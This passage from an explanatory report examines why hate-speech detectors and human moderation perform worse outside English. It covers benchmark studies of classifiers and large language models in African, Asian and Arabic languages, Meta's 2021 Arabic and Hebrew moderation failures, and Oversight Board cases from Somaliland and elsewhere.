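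Prevalence cannot explain a difference in scores between two detectors tested on the same tweets. On tweets from Nigeria, an open-source classifier built for them scored 30.9%, while Perspective scored 8.6%, so this comparison is the best evidence in HateDay that a detector designed for one country can outperform a general one. The Nigerian classifier had an advantage, though, because HateDay's labelling instructions were partly based on those used for the classifier's training data.

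### New posts in Bangla

The difference in the prevalence of hate speech between academic datasets and real tweets probably also explains part of the fall from 40% to 9.4%. A study of Bangla (Bengali) suggests what happens when hate speech is not scarce in the new posts. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained six classifiers on about 120,000 posts from existing datasets. Three used BanglaBERT, a language model trained on Bangla websites, and three used a simpler method. The team did not test any general-purpose large language models.

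They then collected about 200 comments from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, of which 35% were explicit hate, 30% were implicit hate (such as sarcasm or coded insults) and 35% were not hateful. The strongest classifier, BanglaBERT on its own, was 91.4% accurate on the merged dataset but 75.3% accurate on the new comments. It did much better on explicit hate (88.2%) than on implicit hate (63.4%). The weakest classifier fell from 84.3% to 62.0%, below the 65% accuracy that would have come from labelling every comment hateful.

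A shortage of hateful posts cannot explain this fall, so the new comments must have differed from the training data in some other way. The labels may account for part of the difference. One of the team's examples of implicit hate is "You're such a great patriot!" followed by a laughing emoji, which mocks a person but does not obviously attack a group. The set of comments is also so small that chance alone could shift a score by about six percentage points in either direction, and 15 of the comments were synthetic. The study gives stronger evidence that classifiers have trouble with indirect hostility than it does for the exact loss of accuracy.

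### What labelled data can change in African languages

If missing data is the main problem, detectors should improve once labelled data is available. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) provides labelled tweets in fifteen African languages. These languages include Amharic and Oromo, for which Facebook had no hate-speech classifier when the war in Ethiopia began, and Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray. Native speakers labelled tweets from 2012 to 2023 as hateful, abusive or neutral, and three or four people usually judged each tweet.

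The team found most of the tweets by searching for keywords, including abusive words suggested by local influencers' followers. The first Hausa searches returned mostly harmless tweets, partly because a word such as *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For several languages, labellers therefore picked out likely examples of abuse before the main labelling began. The share of hateful tweets, which ranges from 3% in Yorùbá to 58% in Tigrinya, thus reflects how the team selected tweets rather than how common hate is.

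Muhammad and colleagues used the labels to train AfroXLMR-76L, a fairly small model for African languages, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and nine open models. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. The trained model averaged 78.2. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 when it received only instructions and 70.8 when it also received 20 labelled examples. All nine open models averaged below 60.

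These averages combine all three labels. The next table shows F1 scores for the hateful label alone in eight of the languages. GPT-4o was given 20 examples.

| Language | Hateful tweets in the dataset | Trained model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3,974 | 88 | 80 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 85 | 64 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 80 | 73 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 78 | 68 |
| Somali | 388 | 33 | 45 |
| Hausa | 343 | 73 | 41 |
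| Yorùbá | 150 | 12 | 53 |
| isiZulu | 147 | 80 | 68 |

The trained model clearly beat GPT-4o in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, which each had more than 2,000 hateful examples. It found hardly any hate in Yorùbá, which had only 150, and GPT-4o did much better there. But the number of examples doesn't fully explain the difference, because the trained model also did well in isiZulu with 147. The Yorùbá and isiZulu scores are based on very few hateful tweets and a single training run, so they could easily change with a different sample.

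The Amharic dataset has fewer than 5,000 tweets and needed 11 labellers, which is a small project for a company of Facebook's size. Because the risk of false alarms is high, Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check the models' decisions.

### How large language models perform as detectors

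Large language models could reduce the need for labelled data, since a company can instruct one model to judge posts in many languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Two experts from each country, with backgrounds in sociology and linguistics, used local laws to suggest which groups the tests should cover. The tests for the Philippines and Vietnam therefore include attacks on people living with HIV, and those for Thailand include attacks on vulnerable workers. Translators adapted 655 sentence templates for each language with the help of language models. Native speakers then checked the finished sentences, and the team kept 13,579 on which all the checkers agreed.

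OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 score in all four languages: 89 in Indonesian, 88 in Vietnamese, 83 in Tagalog and 80 in Thai. Google's Gemini scored between 76 and 85, and DeepSeek between 66 and 77. The nine open models varied more, and the weakest scored 54 in Tagalog. These scores would not carry over to a live platform, because about two-thirds of the test sentences are hateful and all are meant to be unambiguous. The tests also exclude, by design, most code-mixing (using two or more languages in one sentence or post), which is common online in Southeast Asia.

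The tests are more useful for showing which kinds of sentences cause errors. Most models did well on threats and slurs. They did worst on sentences that quote a hateful statement to condemn it, and they often flagged sentences that negate such a statement. On a real platform, these errors would lead to the removal of posts by people objecting to hatred.

Training on labelled data again improved some scores. Ng and colleagues trained the nine open models on up to 5,000 social media posts per language. Google's Gemma rose from 77 to 82 in Thai and from 83 to 89 in Vietnamese, overtaking o3 in both. In Indonesian, however, one model fell from 67 to 56. The researchers think this was probably because hateful posts were heavily outnumbered in the training data.

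In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) gave five models about 4,500 posts in Urdu, which has about 246 million speakers, and checked whether the models labelled the English translations the same way. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their label for 16–18% of the posts. Two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changed theirs for 27% and 32%. Depending on the model, between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts were labelled hateful or offensive in English but normal in Urdu. Those are percentages of all posts, including harmless ones, so the share of harmful posts that a model labelled normal in Urdu would be higher.

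This test measures whether a model gives the same post the same label in Urdu and English. It shows that the labels can differ, but either may be wrong, so it does not show how often the Urdu label is mistaken. Translation can also add or remove an insult. When Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated the test on 125 posts with Google Translate, the three larger models changed 12–15% of their labels, compared with 19–25% with a weaker translation program.

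Native speakers provide a better standard. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two guard models (language models trained to flag harmful text). They measured how reliably each system scored harmful sentences higher than harmless ones that resemble them. Unlike average precision, this measure does not rise with the share of harmful sentences, so it allows a fairer comparison between languages.

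In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems were better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Sabadin and colleagues also found that if a company reports only wrongly flagged posts, the language in which its system performs worst can appear to be treated most fairly, because a detector that flags almost nothing wrongly flags few posts. Two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, but they used public test sentences and did not test any commercial service.

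*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, the newest general-purpose model in any of these studies, on tweets from the same day as HateDay. The model reached high recall only with very low precision. None of these studies covers the stronger models that AI companies have released since then. To find 90% of the hateful posts in the invented million and be right about half of what it flags, any new model could wrongly flag only about one in every 370 of the other posts.

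## Why do detectors fail in a new language?

A hate-speech detector depends on the text it learns from, the labels people attach to posts and the rules behind those labels, and any of these may suit one language but not another. People who build detectors described these problems to Shahid and colleagues, who interviewed 22 specialists for 40 to 60 minutes each. Six specialized in Tamil, six in Swahili, five in Maghrebi Arabic (the spoken Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) and three in Quechua, and two build moderation tools for Indian languages. Fifteen were native speakers of one of the four main languages.

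The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights organisation, studied the same four languages over 18 months. It surveyed 562 frequent social media users, interviewed 69 experts (including moderators and company staff), and held roundtables with 39 language-technology specialists. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results. Mona Elswah co-wrote both studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

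Users can report harm but can seldom see its cause. In the survey for CDT's *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025), 83 people said a platform had removed or restricted their posts. Of these, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence them, and one thought it did not understand their language. The specialists' accounts are therefore a better guide to the causes.

### Too little text, or the wrong kind

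A language model first learns from large amounts of ordinary text and only later from posts labelled as hateful or harmless. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, note that English makes up more than 90% of the training text of some models. In Tigrinya, the only long texts on the web may be a handful of Wikipedia articles or parliamentary proceedings. Other web pages in such languages are often machine translations from English that contain words native speakers don't use.

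Even well-written training text may be unsuitable. Quechua specialists told Shahid and colleagues that technology companies rely on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts. Tamil has a formal written variety and a spoken one that people often use online, but much of the training text comes from sources such as government documents and classical literature. A model trained on these sources learns from few examples of how people quarrel on social media.

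Models can also learn false associations from text. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, 2025), an article on the Maghreb, reports that content creators noticed Instagram appeared to hide comments containing "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great"), a common expression of prayer and joy. A specialist who had worked at Meta told Shahid and colleagues that the phrase appears in Western news mostly in reports of terrorism, so models trained on that news learn to associate it with terrorism.

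Machine translation can hide these problems from the company. According to Elswah and colleagues, platforms test their systems on machine-translated benchmarks. A test sentence translated from English contains the kinds of insult that English speakers use, so a detector can pass without processing any local insults.

### What carries over from other languages

Companies try to make up for missing text with multilingual models, which are trained on text in many languages. Such a model represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of the Turkish words *yağmur* ("rain") and *şemsiye* ("umbrella"). Even if the two never appear together in the training text, a model that has linked each to its English equivalent can connect them, because "rain" and "umbrella" often occur together in English.

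What a model learns from labels in one language can carry over to another in the same way. When engineers train the model on English posts labelled as hateful, the model learns which patterns of numbers go with that label. A Turkish threat with a similar pattern then gets a high score, even though nobody has labelled any Turkish posts.

This works best for what the two languages share, such as how a sentence expresses a command or shows who should do what to whom. It works less well for words with a local meaning. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of the Basque word *uso* ("dove"), which people often use as a homophobic insult. A model that links it to the English word may associate it with peace. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022), a study of detectors with labelled examples in only one language, also singled out slurs as a reason these detectors fail in other languages.

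In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) measured how well hate speech detection transfers between 14 languages. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on labelled posts in one language, tested it on all 14, and repeated this for each language. They scored each test by averaging F1 for the hateful and harmless labels. Most of the test sets were about half hateful, so random guessing would score about 50, and the scores are weak evidence of performance on a live platform.

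The model trained on English scored 78 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German, compared with 94, 90 and 90 for models trained on those languages. The model trained on Urdu scored 85 in Hindi, as high as the model trained on Hindi. Urdu and Hindi share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary. At the other extreme, the model trained on Chinese scored 38 in Arabic, worse than guessing.

Similarity between languages was the best predictor of how much carried over. Dataset size and whether the posts came from the same years mattered less. Bokaei and colleagues hypothesize that shared culture explains some of the remaining differences. People who speak closely related languages often live near one another and may share insults as well as grammar, so the effects of language and culture are hard to separate.

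The team also trained models on several languages together. The table shows scores for six of the 14 languages. For the "equal shares" column, the team used 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts from each language.

| Language tested | Trained on that language | Trained on all 14 | All 14, equal shares | Trained on a group of similar languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
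| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

The Persian results show that adding languages can itself lower a model's score. Only 2,060 Persian training posts were available, so the model trained on equal shares had almost as many of them as the model trained on Persian alone, yet it scored 13 points lower. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality" and attribute it to a model's limited capacity. But adding only Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian raised the Persian score to 83. The team chose its language groups after seeing which languages worked well together on the same data, so a new language might gain less. Grouping raised the scores of two smaller models by a little over two points on average.

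### Word forms, mixed languages and Latin letters

Before a model processes a post, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in the training text. Frequent English words end up as single pieces. The method suits English because an English verb has only a few forms.

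Quechua, Tamil and Swahili build long words from many parts, so one root can appear in thousands of forms, most of them rare. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") consists of *rima-* ("speak"), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A tokeniser trained on little Quechua might cut it into, say, *rim*, *anqa* and *kuma*, which would make it harder for the model to connect the word with other forms of "speak". A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that results improved significantly with a tokeniser based on the language's grammar.

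Programs that standardize spelling cause similar errors. In Tamil, *amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes". Some people write *aammaa* for an enthusiastic "yes", but others distort "mother" into the same spelling in insults aimed at women. When a program standardizes *aammaa*, it can pick the wrong word and remove the evidence of the insult.

Complex word forms make detection harder, but labelled data can apparently overcome much of the difficulty. Turkish builds long words from many endings, yet the model that Bokaei and colleagues trained on about 9,000 Turkish posts scored 90, the same as the Spanish and German models. In AfriHate, the model trained on African languages did very well in Swahili. Scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable, but these results make it unlikely that word structure alone explains the failures.

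Mixing languages, or writing them in a different script, causes errors at an earlier step, when a program identifies a post's language. Many Tamil speakers write Tamil in Latin letters and combine it with English, a mixture known as Tanglish. Arabic speakers began writing in Latin letters because their software and devices did not properly support Arabic script. The program may misidentify such a post as English because of its letters, and the post then goes to the wrong classifier or labeller. Tamil specialists said that these programs also confuse Tanglish with mixtures of English and Kannada or Telugu, because Tamil, Kannada and Telugu share many roots.

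Sabadin and colleagues tested systems on hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words. The larger of two guard models from the same family missed 9–24% of them in nine languages but 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. A keyword list with its Hindi entries in the Devanagari script missed all of these Hindi sentences. A toxicity classifier missed only 19% of them, though it flagged 58% of harmless sentences that resembled hate. These differences suggest that the failures come from how engineers built and trained each system, not from Hindi itself.

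### Dialects and changing insults

Companies often treat a language as uniform even though its speakers use some words differently. One interviewee gave Shahid and colleagues the example of a word that means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another. Labellers from the two regions would label the same post differently. But training methods usually keep only one label per post, so the detector applies one region's interpretation everywhere.

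Such errors can also lead to wrongful removals. Nicholas and Bhatia cite Palestinian activists who said platforms removed their posts about human rights abuses because of a word associated with a terrorist group in another Arabic-speaking community. Quechua varieties can differ greatly, and even speakers of the same dialect may spell a word differently.

A word's meaning can change with events as well as places. A detector that learned to flag *madoadoa* from posts about Kenya's 2007–08 election could later flag a harmless post about a leopard's spots, and it would miss the song lyric that people used in 2022. Researchers struggled to follow such changes even before platforms closed off most of their data. In 2018–19, Twitter's free service gave them only the previous two weeks of posts.

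Some users disguise words to avoid filters. Elswah and colleagues found that Tamil users add asterisks or put spaces inside words, while users in the Maghreb replace letters with numbers, leave the dots off Arabic letters or use a watermelon emoji for Palestine. Many do this to keep ordinary political posts online, but people who spread hatred can use the same tricks. After engineers train a detector to recognize one disguise, users can invent another.

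### Labels and rules from elsewhere

A detector learns the judgments of the people who labelled its training data. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that Americans use "dawg" for a friend, but that it is disrespectful in Kenya. The specialist said Google's Perspective missed such cases because it applied American standards to Kenyan posts. A Tamil specialist worked with activists and survivors of harassment, who recognised comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of a wider pattern of abuse. The specialist expected that gig workers, who are usually men, would have labelled such comments harmless.

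Missing context can change labels even within one country. In a 2019 US experiment that Sabadin and colleagues describe, labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if the researchers had told them it was probably in African American English. English has more training data than any other language, so a lack of data cannot fully explain such errors.

Native speakers can disagree about what counts as hateful. The French part of the tests used by Sabadin and colleagues included sentences that resembled hate but were meant to be harmless. Native-speaking experts had written or checked these sentences, yet other native speakers labelled 55% of them hateful. Local labellers can correct an outsider's misunderstanding, but a company still has to decide what to do when those labellers disagree with each other.

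Labels also depend on a platform's written rules. If the rules leave out a group, labellers have no reason to mark attacks on it, and the classifier learns to leave those attacks up. Users in CDT's Tamil research said that American platforms did not moderate caste-based harassment because their policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. The Centre for Internet & Society interviewed 12 scholars and activists from marginalised caste and Indigenous groups in India, whose accounts show that members of these groups regularly face hate and harassment online. According to a 2019 study cited by CDT, caste-based attacks made up 13% of hateful content on Facebook in India.

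The wording of the rules may be only part of the problem. A Tamil journalist told CDT that platforms take down one insult in Hindi when people report it but never remove caste slurs in Tamil. If that is right, a rule against such insults exists, but the platforms don't apply it in Tamil. Former Quechua moderators described a clearer gap in the rules. Harmful posts stayed up because the insults had no Spanish equivalent in the policy, so the moderators could not point to a violation.

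### Is data really scarce?

Shahid and colleagues argue that the phrase "data scarcity" hides decisions about who can use data and where companies spend money. Companies and researchers often use the phrase to explain why a detector fails in Tamil or Swahili, but people write posts in these languages every day, and the platforms hold them. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers study public posts, while using public posts to train its own models. Reddit restricted access to its data shortly before agreeing to let OpenAI train on it.

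The argument about money rests partly on a widely reported figure, cited by Shahid and colleagues, that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, home to about 10% of its users. Interviewees also described companies that wanted local people to work for free. A Quechua linguist said that when Quechua specialists contacted Google, it proposed that they work as volunteers. A Tamil fact-checker told CDT that they had asked a company to add Tamil to its subtitling tool, and it replied that Tamil speakers were less than 2% of the world's population.

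Some resources for building Tamil detectors already exist. The Indian group Tattle maintains a public list of more than 600 slurs in Indian languages, including Tamil, but CDT could not establish whether platforms use such lists. Al Amin, Aftahee and colleagues (2025), in *Hinterwelt@LT-EDI 2025*, trained detectors on 7,875 labelled Tamil comments about caste and migration. A policy lead at an American social media company told CDT that, after the Easter 2019 bombings in Sri Lanka, the company quietly deployed a tool that could limit hate speech in local languages, although the prevailing account was that it had no classifiers in Tamil or Sinhala. The policy lead thought the tool was a hate-speech classifier but was not sure, and did not know whether the company had lacked resources or willingness, so this account is suggestive at best.

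Nicholas and Bhatia explain the low investment in economic terms. Any company can collect good text from the open web, so a company that pays to create some gains little advantage over its competitors. Academics also have little incentive to work on languages other than English. Of 5,290 papers published by the main association for computational linguistics between May 2022 and January 2023, 311 named English in their abstracts and 27 named German, the next most common language. Another 4,720 named no language, which almost always means they were about English.

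Detectors do improve when they learn from labelled posts in the right language, so the technical explanation is correct on that point. But a few thousand posts can be enough, as the Persian and Amharic datasets show. Large platforms could afford to label that number in many languages, so the shortage of labelled data in Tamil, Swahili and Arabic seems to be largely a result of low investment.

Shahid and colleagues also argue that methods designed around English would still serve these languages badly if more data became available. The results for Turkish and Swahili are evidence against a strong version of this claim, but the Arabic results support a weaker one. PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages, including Arabic, yet it was one of the guard models that stayed close to chance in Arabic in tests by Sabadin and colleagues. The researchers note that recent guard models rely heavily on machine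 translations of English safety data. They did not test whether this caused the poor result, but that explanation would fit with what HateDay suggests, that the content of the training data matters more than the amount.

The argument about hidden causes is weakest for Quechua, which has about 10 million speakers, a mainly oral tradition and much less text online. Specialists said the datasets they build are often the first of their kind. Access to platform data would help them less than it would help researchers working on Tamil or Swahili.

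Many of the interviewees would benefit from more funding and better access to data, and nobody has measured how much each change would improve a detector. The table therefore gives only a rough judgement of what would fix each cause and how long the fix would last.

| Cause | Consultation | Money | Data | When the fix goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or translated text | Helps to find good text | Needed | Main remedy | After several years, sooner for slang |
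| Word-splitting that suits English | Local linguists can help | Main remedy | Helps | When the company changes its model |
| Mixed languages and Latin letters | Helps to identify local styles | Needed | Main remedy | Within a few years |
| Dialects treated as one language | Shows which differences matter | Main remedy | Needed | Slowly |
| Insults that change with events | Main remedy, if repeated | Needed for fast updates | Helps | Within weeks or months |
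| Labels from outsiders | Main remedy | Needed to pay local labellers | Helps little without new labels | As meanings change |
| Rules that omit local groups | Main remedy | Helps little | Needed to retrain the detector | When new groups become targets |

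## Do removals, user reports and appeals work equally well in every language?

Platforms depend partly on users to correct mistakes made by detectors and reviewers. A user can report a harmful post that is still online, or appeal the removal of a harmless one. If reports and appeals also work badly in a language, both kinds of mistake last longer.

### How one system makes both kinds of error

Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error, flagging harmless posts or missing hateful ones, but increases the other. A classifier that is bad at telling hateful posts from harmless ones will make many errors of both kinds at any threshold the company chooses.

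Suppose that in one language a classifier mostly flags posts with words for weapons, martyrs and armed groups. It misses many abusive posts that don't contain these words and flags many news reports that do. Speakers of this language then see more abuse and lose more of their own posts.

Removing too much and removing too little can harm the same people, because those under attack often quote the threats against them, name armed groups and post pictures of the dead, which can get their own posts wrongly removed. The two errors can also occur in different languages. Palestinians write mainly in Arabic, and some of the incitement against them is in Hebrew, so a platform that removes too much Arabic and too little Hebrew takes down their legitimate posts and leaves up incitement against them.

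### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to eleven days of fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. That September, the Oversight Board recommended that an independent body examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the review from BSR, which had also assessed Facebook's impact in Myanmar, and published it in September 2022.

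BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, and examined internal data and individual cases. It found that Meta had wrongly removed some content and left up some harmful content in both Arabic and Hebrew, but had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and had apparently left up more harmful content in Hebrew. Meta's systems also detected potentially violating posts in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew before anyone reported them.

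Meta had a classifier for "hostile speech" in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because their training data included human reviewers' mistakes. BSR also suspected that Meta had sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect, but listed this only as a possible cause for Meta to investigate.

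Meta's rules added to the imbalance. Its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which is partly based on American counterterrorism law, prohibited praise of listed groups, including Hamas. The policy made no exception for praising what a listed group did as a government, so Palestinians could break it by discussing their own politics. Meta also treated violations of this policy as more severe than hate speech or incitement to violence, and punished them with longer restrictions.

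At least one error came from a lack of local knowledge. An employee of a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Al-Aqsa is also a mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Israeli police had entered it days earlier, and people were using the hashtag to discuss it. Almost any Arabic speaker could have prevented the mistake, but nobody at Meta had to approve the change.

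The comparison between the languages is less certain than these causes. BSR had no data on how many posts in Israel or the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so it could not say how many should have been removed. Meta also had no measure of missed harm, and the finding about Hebrew is based on documents and interviews.

BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, but it did find several rules and practices that affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but described Meta's actions against Palestinian voices as "constant and deliberate". BSR relied on Meta for its data, so it could have missed intentional bias, but the gaps in staff, software and rules would have produced much the same pattern even without intent.

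### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its reply, Meta (2022) committed to carrying out ten of them and parts of four more, but said this was not an admission of BSR's findings. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 as fully implemented. The table shows what happened to six of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer in 2022 | Outcome by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a working Hebrew classifier | Already launched | In use since 2022 |
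| Have Meta's own staff approve additions to blocklists | Already in place | In use since 2022 |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Assessing feasibility | Launched in November 2024 |
| Tell users exactly how a post broke a rule | Implementing in part | No further action |
| Publish the number of government requests to remove posts that break Meta's rules but not the law | Implementing | Still in progress |
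| Measure hate speech by the group it attacks | Assessing feasibility | No further action |

Meta introduced dialect routing three and a half years after the crisis, when another war in Gaza had been going on for over a year. Meta expects the system to reduce errors but did not publish error rates from before and after the change. It dropped the plan to measure hate speech by target because of limited resources and other priorities. Local people and outside experts had already given their advice, but Meta lacked the money or the willingness to spend it.

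### Where the 77% figure comes from

*Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, an article in Wired, reports on a leaked internal Facebook document from December 2020 about moderation in the Middle East and North Africa. According to the document, algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. This figure often appears in discussions of wrongful removals in Arabic, but Facebook told Wired that it was wrong.

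Later accounts changed what the 77% figure describes. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, attributes the errors to human moderators. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by the American digital-rights group EFF, describes the 77% as posts that algorithms "incorrectly deleted", although platforms do not always remove flagged posts.

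The 77% figure most plausibly means that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist content were harmless. If it meant that the algorithms flagged 77% of all harmless posts, they would have flagged most of what people wrote in Arabic. Wired's description of the result as worse than a coin flip is misleading, because if one post in 1,000 supported terrorism and Facebook flagged posts by tossing a coin, 99.9% of the flags would be wrong. Still, a precision of 23% is far too low for automatic removal. The figure does not show that Arabic speakers were treated worse than English speakers, which would require an English figure measured in the same way.

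According to the same document, when owners of disabled advertising accounts appealed, nearly half were found to have lost their accounts by mistake. This figure covers only people who appealed, who were probably more likely than others to have a good case.

### "Shaheed" and news about armed groups

Some users respond to wrongful removals by avoiding certain words. A Palestinian journalist whose Facebook page had been taken down repeatedly learned to avoid the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner", according to Arab News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, another copy of the Associated Press story.

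The Arabic word *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr". It can honour someone who died carrying out an attack, but Arabic speakers also use it for civilians killed in war and people who die in accidents. Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, and removed the post. Even a news report or neutral discussion about such a person could therefore break the rule by using the word.

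Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on the rule. In an opinion published in March 2024 and listed in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Board recommended that Meta end the blanket ban and remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta agreed that July. Arabic speakers could have explained the word's different meanings at little cost before Meta wrote the rule.

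The policy on dangerous organisations has also led to the removal of news in other languages. In one case, Meta took down an Urdu newspaper's report of an announcement by a Taliban spokesperson. The Oversight Board overturned the decision and asked Meta to devote more capacity to finding such errors in all languages. The Board's *Mention of Al Shabaab* (2024) describes a case from Somalia in which Meta removed an apparent news outlet's post about soldiers fighting the terrorist group Al-Shabaab. Meta restored the post once the Board asked about it.

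### A journalist's page in Somaliland

Human reviewers can also remove lawful posts when no classifier has made an error. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) concerns a Somali-language Facebook page with about 90,000 followers that describes itself as freelance journalism. The authorities in Somaliland, a self-declared republic that Somalia regards as part of its territory, put heavy pressure on the press. In January 2025 the page published four posts about politics, two of which mentioned that the government had banned coverage of the president's foreign trip.

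Two users reported the page. A reviewer decided that it violated Meta's policy on hateful conduct and took it down, along with the four posts, which nobody had reported. When the page's owner appealed, six reviewers, including the one who had made the original decisions, carried out eight reviews of the four posts, and Meta upheld every removal. The owner also appealed the page's removal, but Meta's systems gave that appeal too low a priority for human review and closed it automatically.

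Meta restored everything after the Board selected the case, and accepted that none of the posts attacked anyone because of a protected characteristic. It also admitted that ten other removals in Somaliland were mistakes. Meta could not explain the original decisions, but it attributed the errors on appeal to reviewers' "lack of concentration due to fatigue" and to a software fault that completed reviews automatically when reviewers left their desks.

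Several safeguards could have caught the mistake:

- Meta keeps a list of sensitive accounts whose posts get a second review, but this page was not on it. The number of followers helps to determine who is listed, which puts journalists in small countries at a disadvantage.
- Another system sends a decision to several reviewers and waits for a majority to agree. Meta did not use it for the original decisions or for the appeal about the page.
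- A protection programme for journalists does not cover Somalia, although the Committee to Protect Journalists ranked the country worst in the world for unpunished murders of journalists every year from 2015 to 2022.

The Board recommended that Meta gather its rules for pages in one place, stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions, give priority to checking removals of whole pages, and enrol journalists in repressive countries for extra review. In *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs Bundle* (2025, updated January 2026), Meta agreed to carry out three of these recommendations in part. For appeals, it agreed only to assess whether it could extend its existing ban on reviewers judging their own decisions, saying that an extension could cause technical errors and delays.

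Local journalists could have told Meta which pages needed protection and warned it about malicious reports from people linked to the state. But consultation would not have made tired reviewers more careful or fixed the software. The Board concluded that Meta had a systemic problem with the quality of Somali-language review. Fourteen wrongful removals are concerning, but they do not show how often reviewers make mistakes in Somali or whether they make fewer in English.

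### What happens when users report harm

In *Deepfakes in the Global South*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2026) looked at reporting from the perspective of people who try to get harmful posts taken down. They focused on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. They held three-hour online workshops with 15 people in Sri Lanka, 22 in India and 12 in Bangladesh, including journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers and activists. Participants judged real and fake media, described cases they knew of, worked through imaginary crises and proposed solutions.

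In the Sri Lankan workshop, a technologist showed that manipulated political content in Sinhala stayed online for weeks despite several reports, while similar English content came down within hours. Participants in all three countries described the same difference. An Indian fact-checker sent a platform forensic evidence that election content was fake and received an automatic reply that the evidence was insufficient. A lawyer in Bangladesh could not find anyone at the platforms to receive a victim's complaint. Sri Lankan participants sometimes took serious cases to personal contacts at the companies, as activists in Myanmar had done a decade earlier.

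These accounts are a reason to investigate the gap, but they do not measure it. The researchers did not test it by reporting matched deepfakes in different languages and timing the responses. The Sinhala and English posts in the demonstration may have differed in audience, number of reports or the rule they broke. The organisers recruited participants through their networks and referrals, and most were urban professionals. Rural people, who have fewer contacts, may well have more trouble getting a response. The introduction to the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026) nevertheless presents the difference between languages as something the study documented.

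A proper test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could find deepfakes of the same kind in several languages, report each one the same number of times, and record how long each one stayed online. They could also record whether the platform asked for more evidence or closed the report automatically.

### Does language affect an appeal to the Oversight Board?

Users whose appeals fail can turn to the Oversight Board, which takes up only a small share of the cases it receives. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, analysed 147 of its decisions from 2020 to 2025. Sixty-one were summary decisions, which are short rulings for cases in which Meta reverses its original decision on a post after the Board asks about it. The other 86 cases went to a full review.

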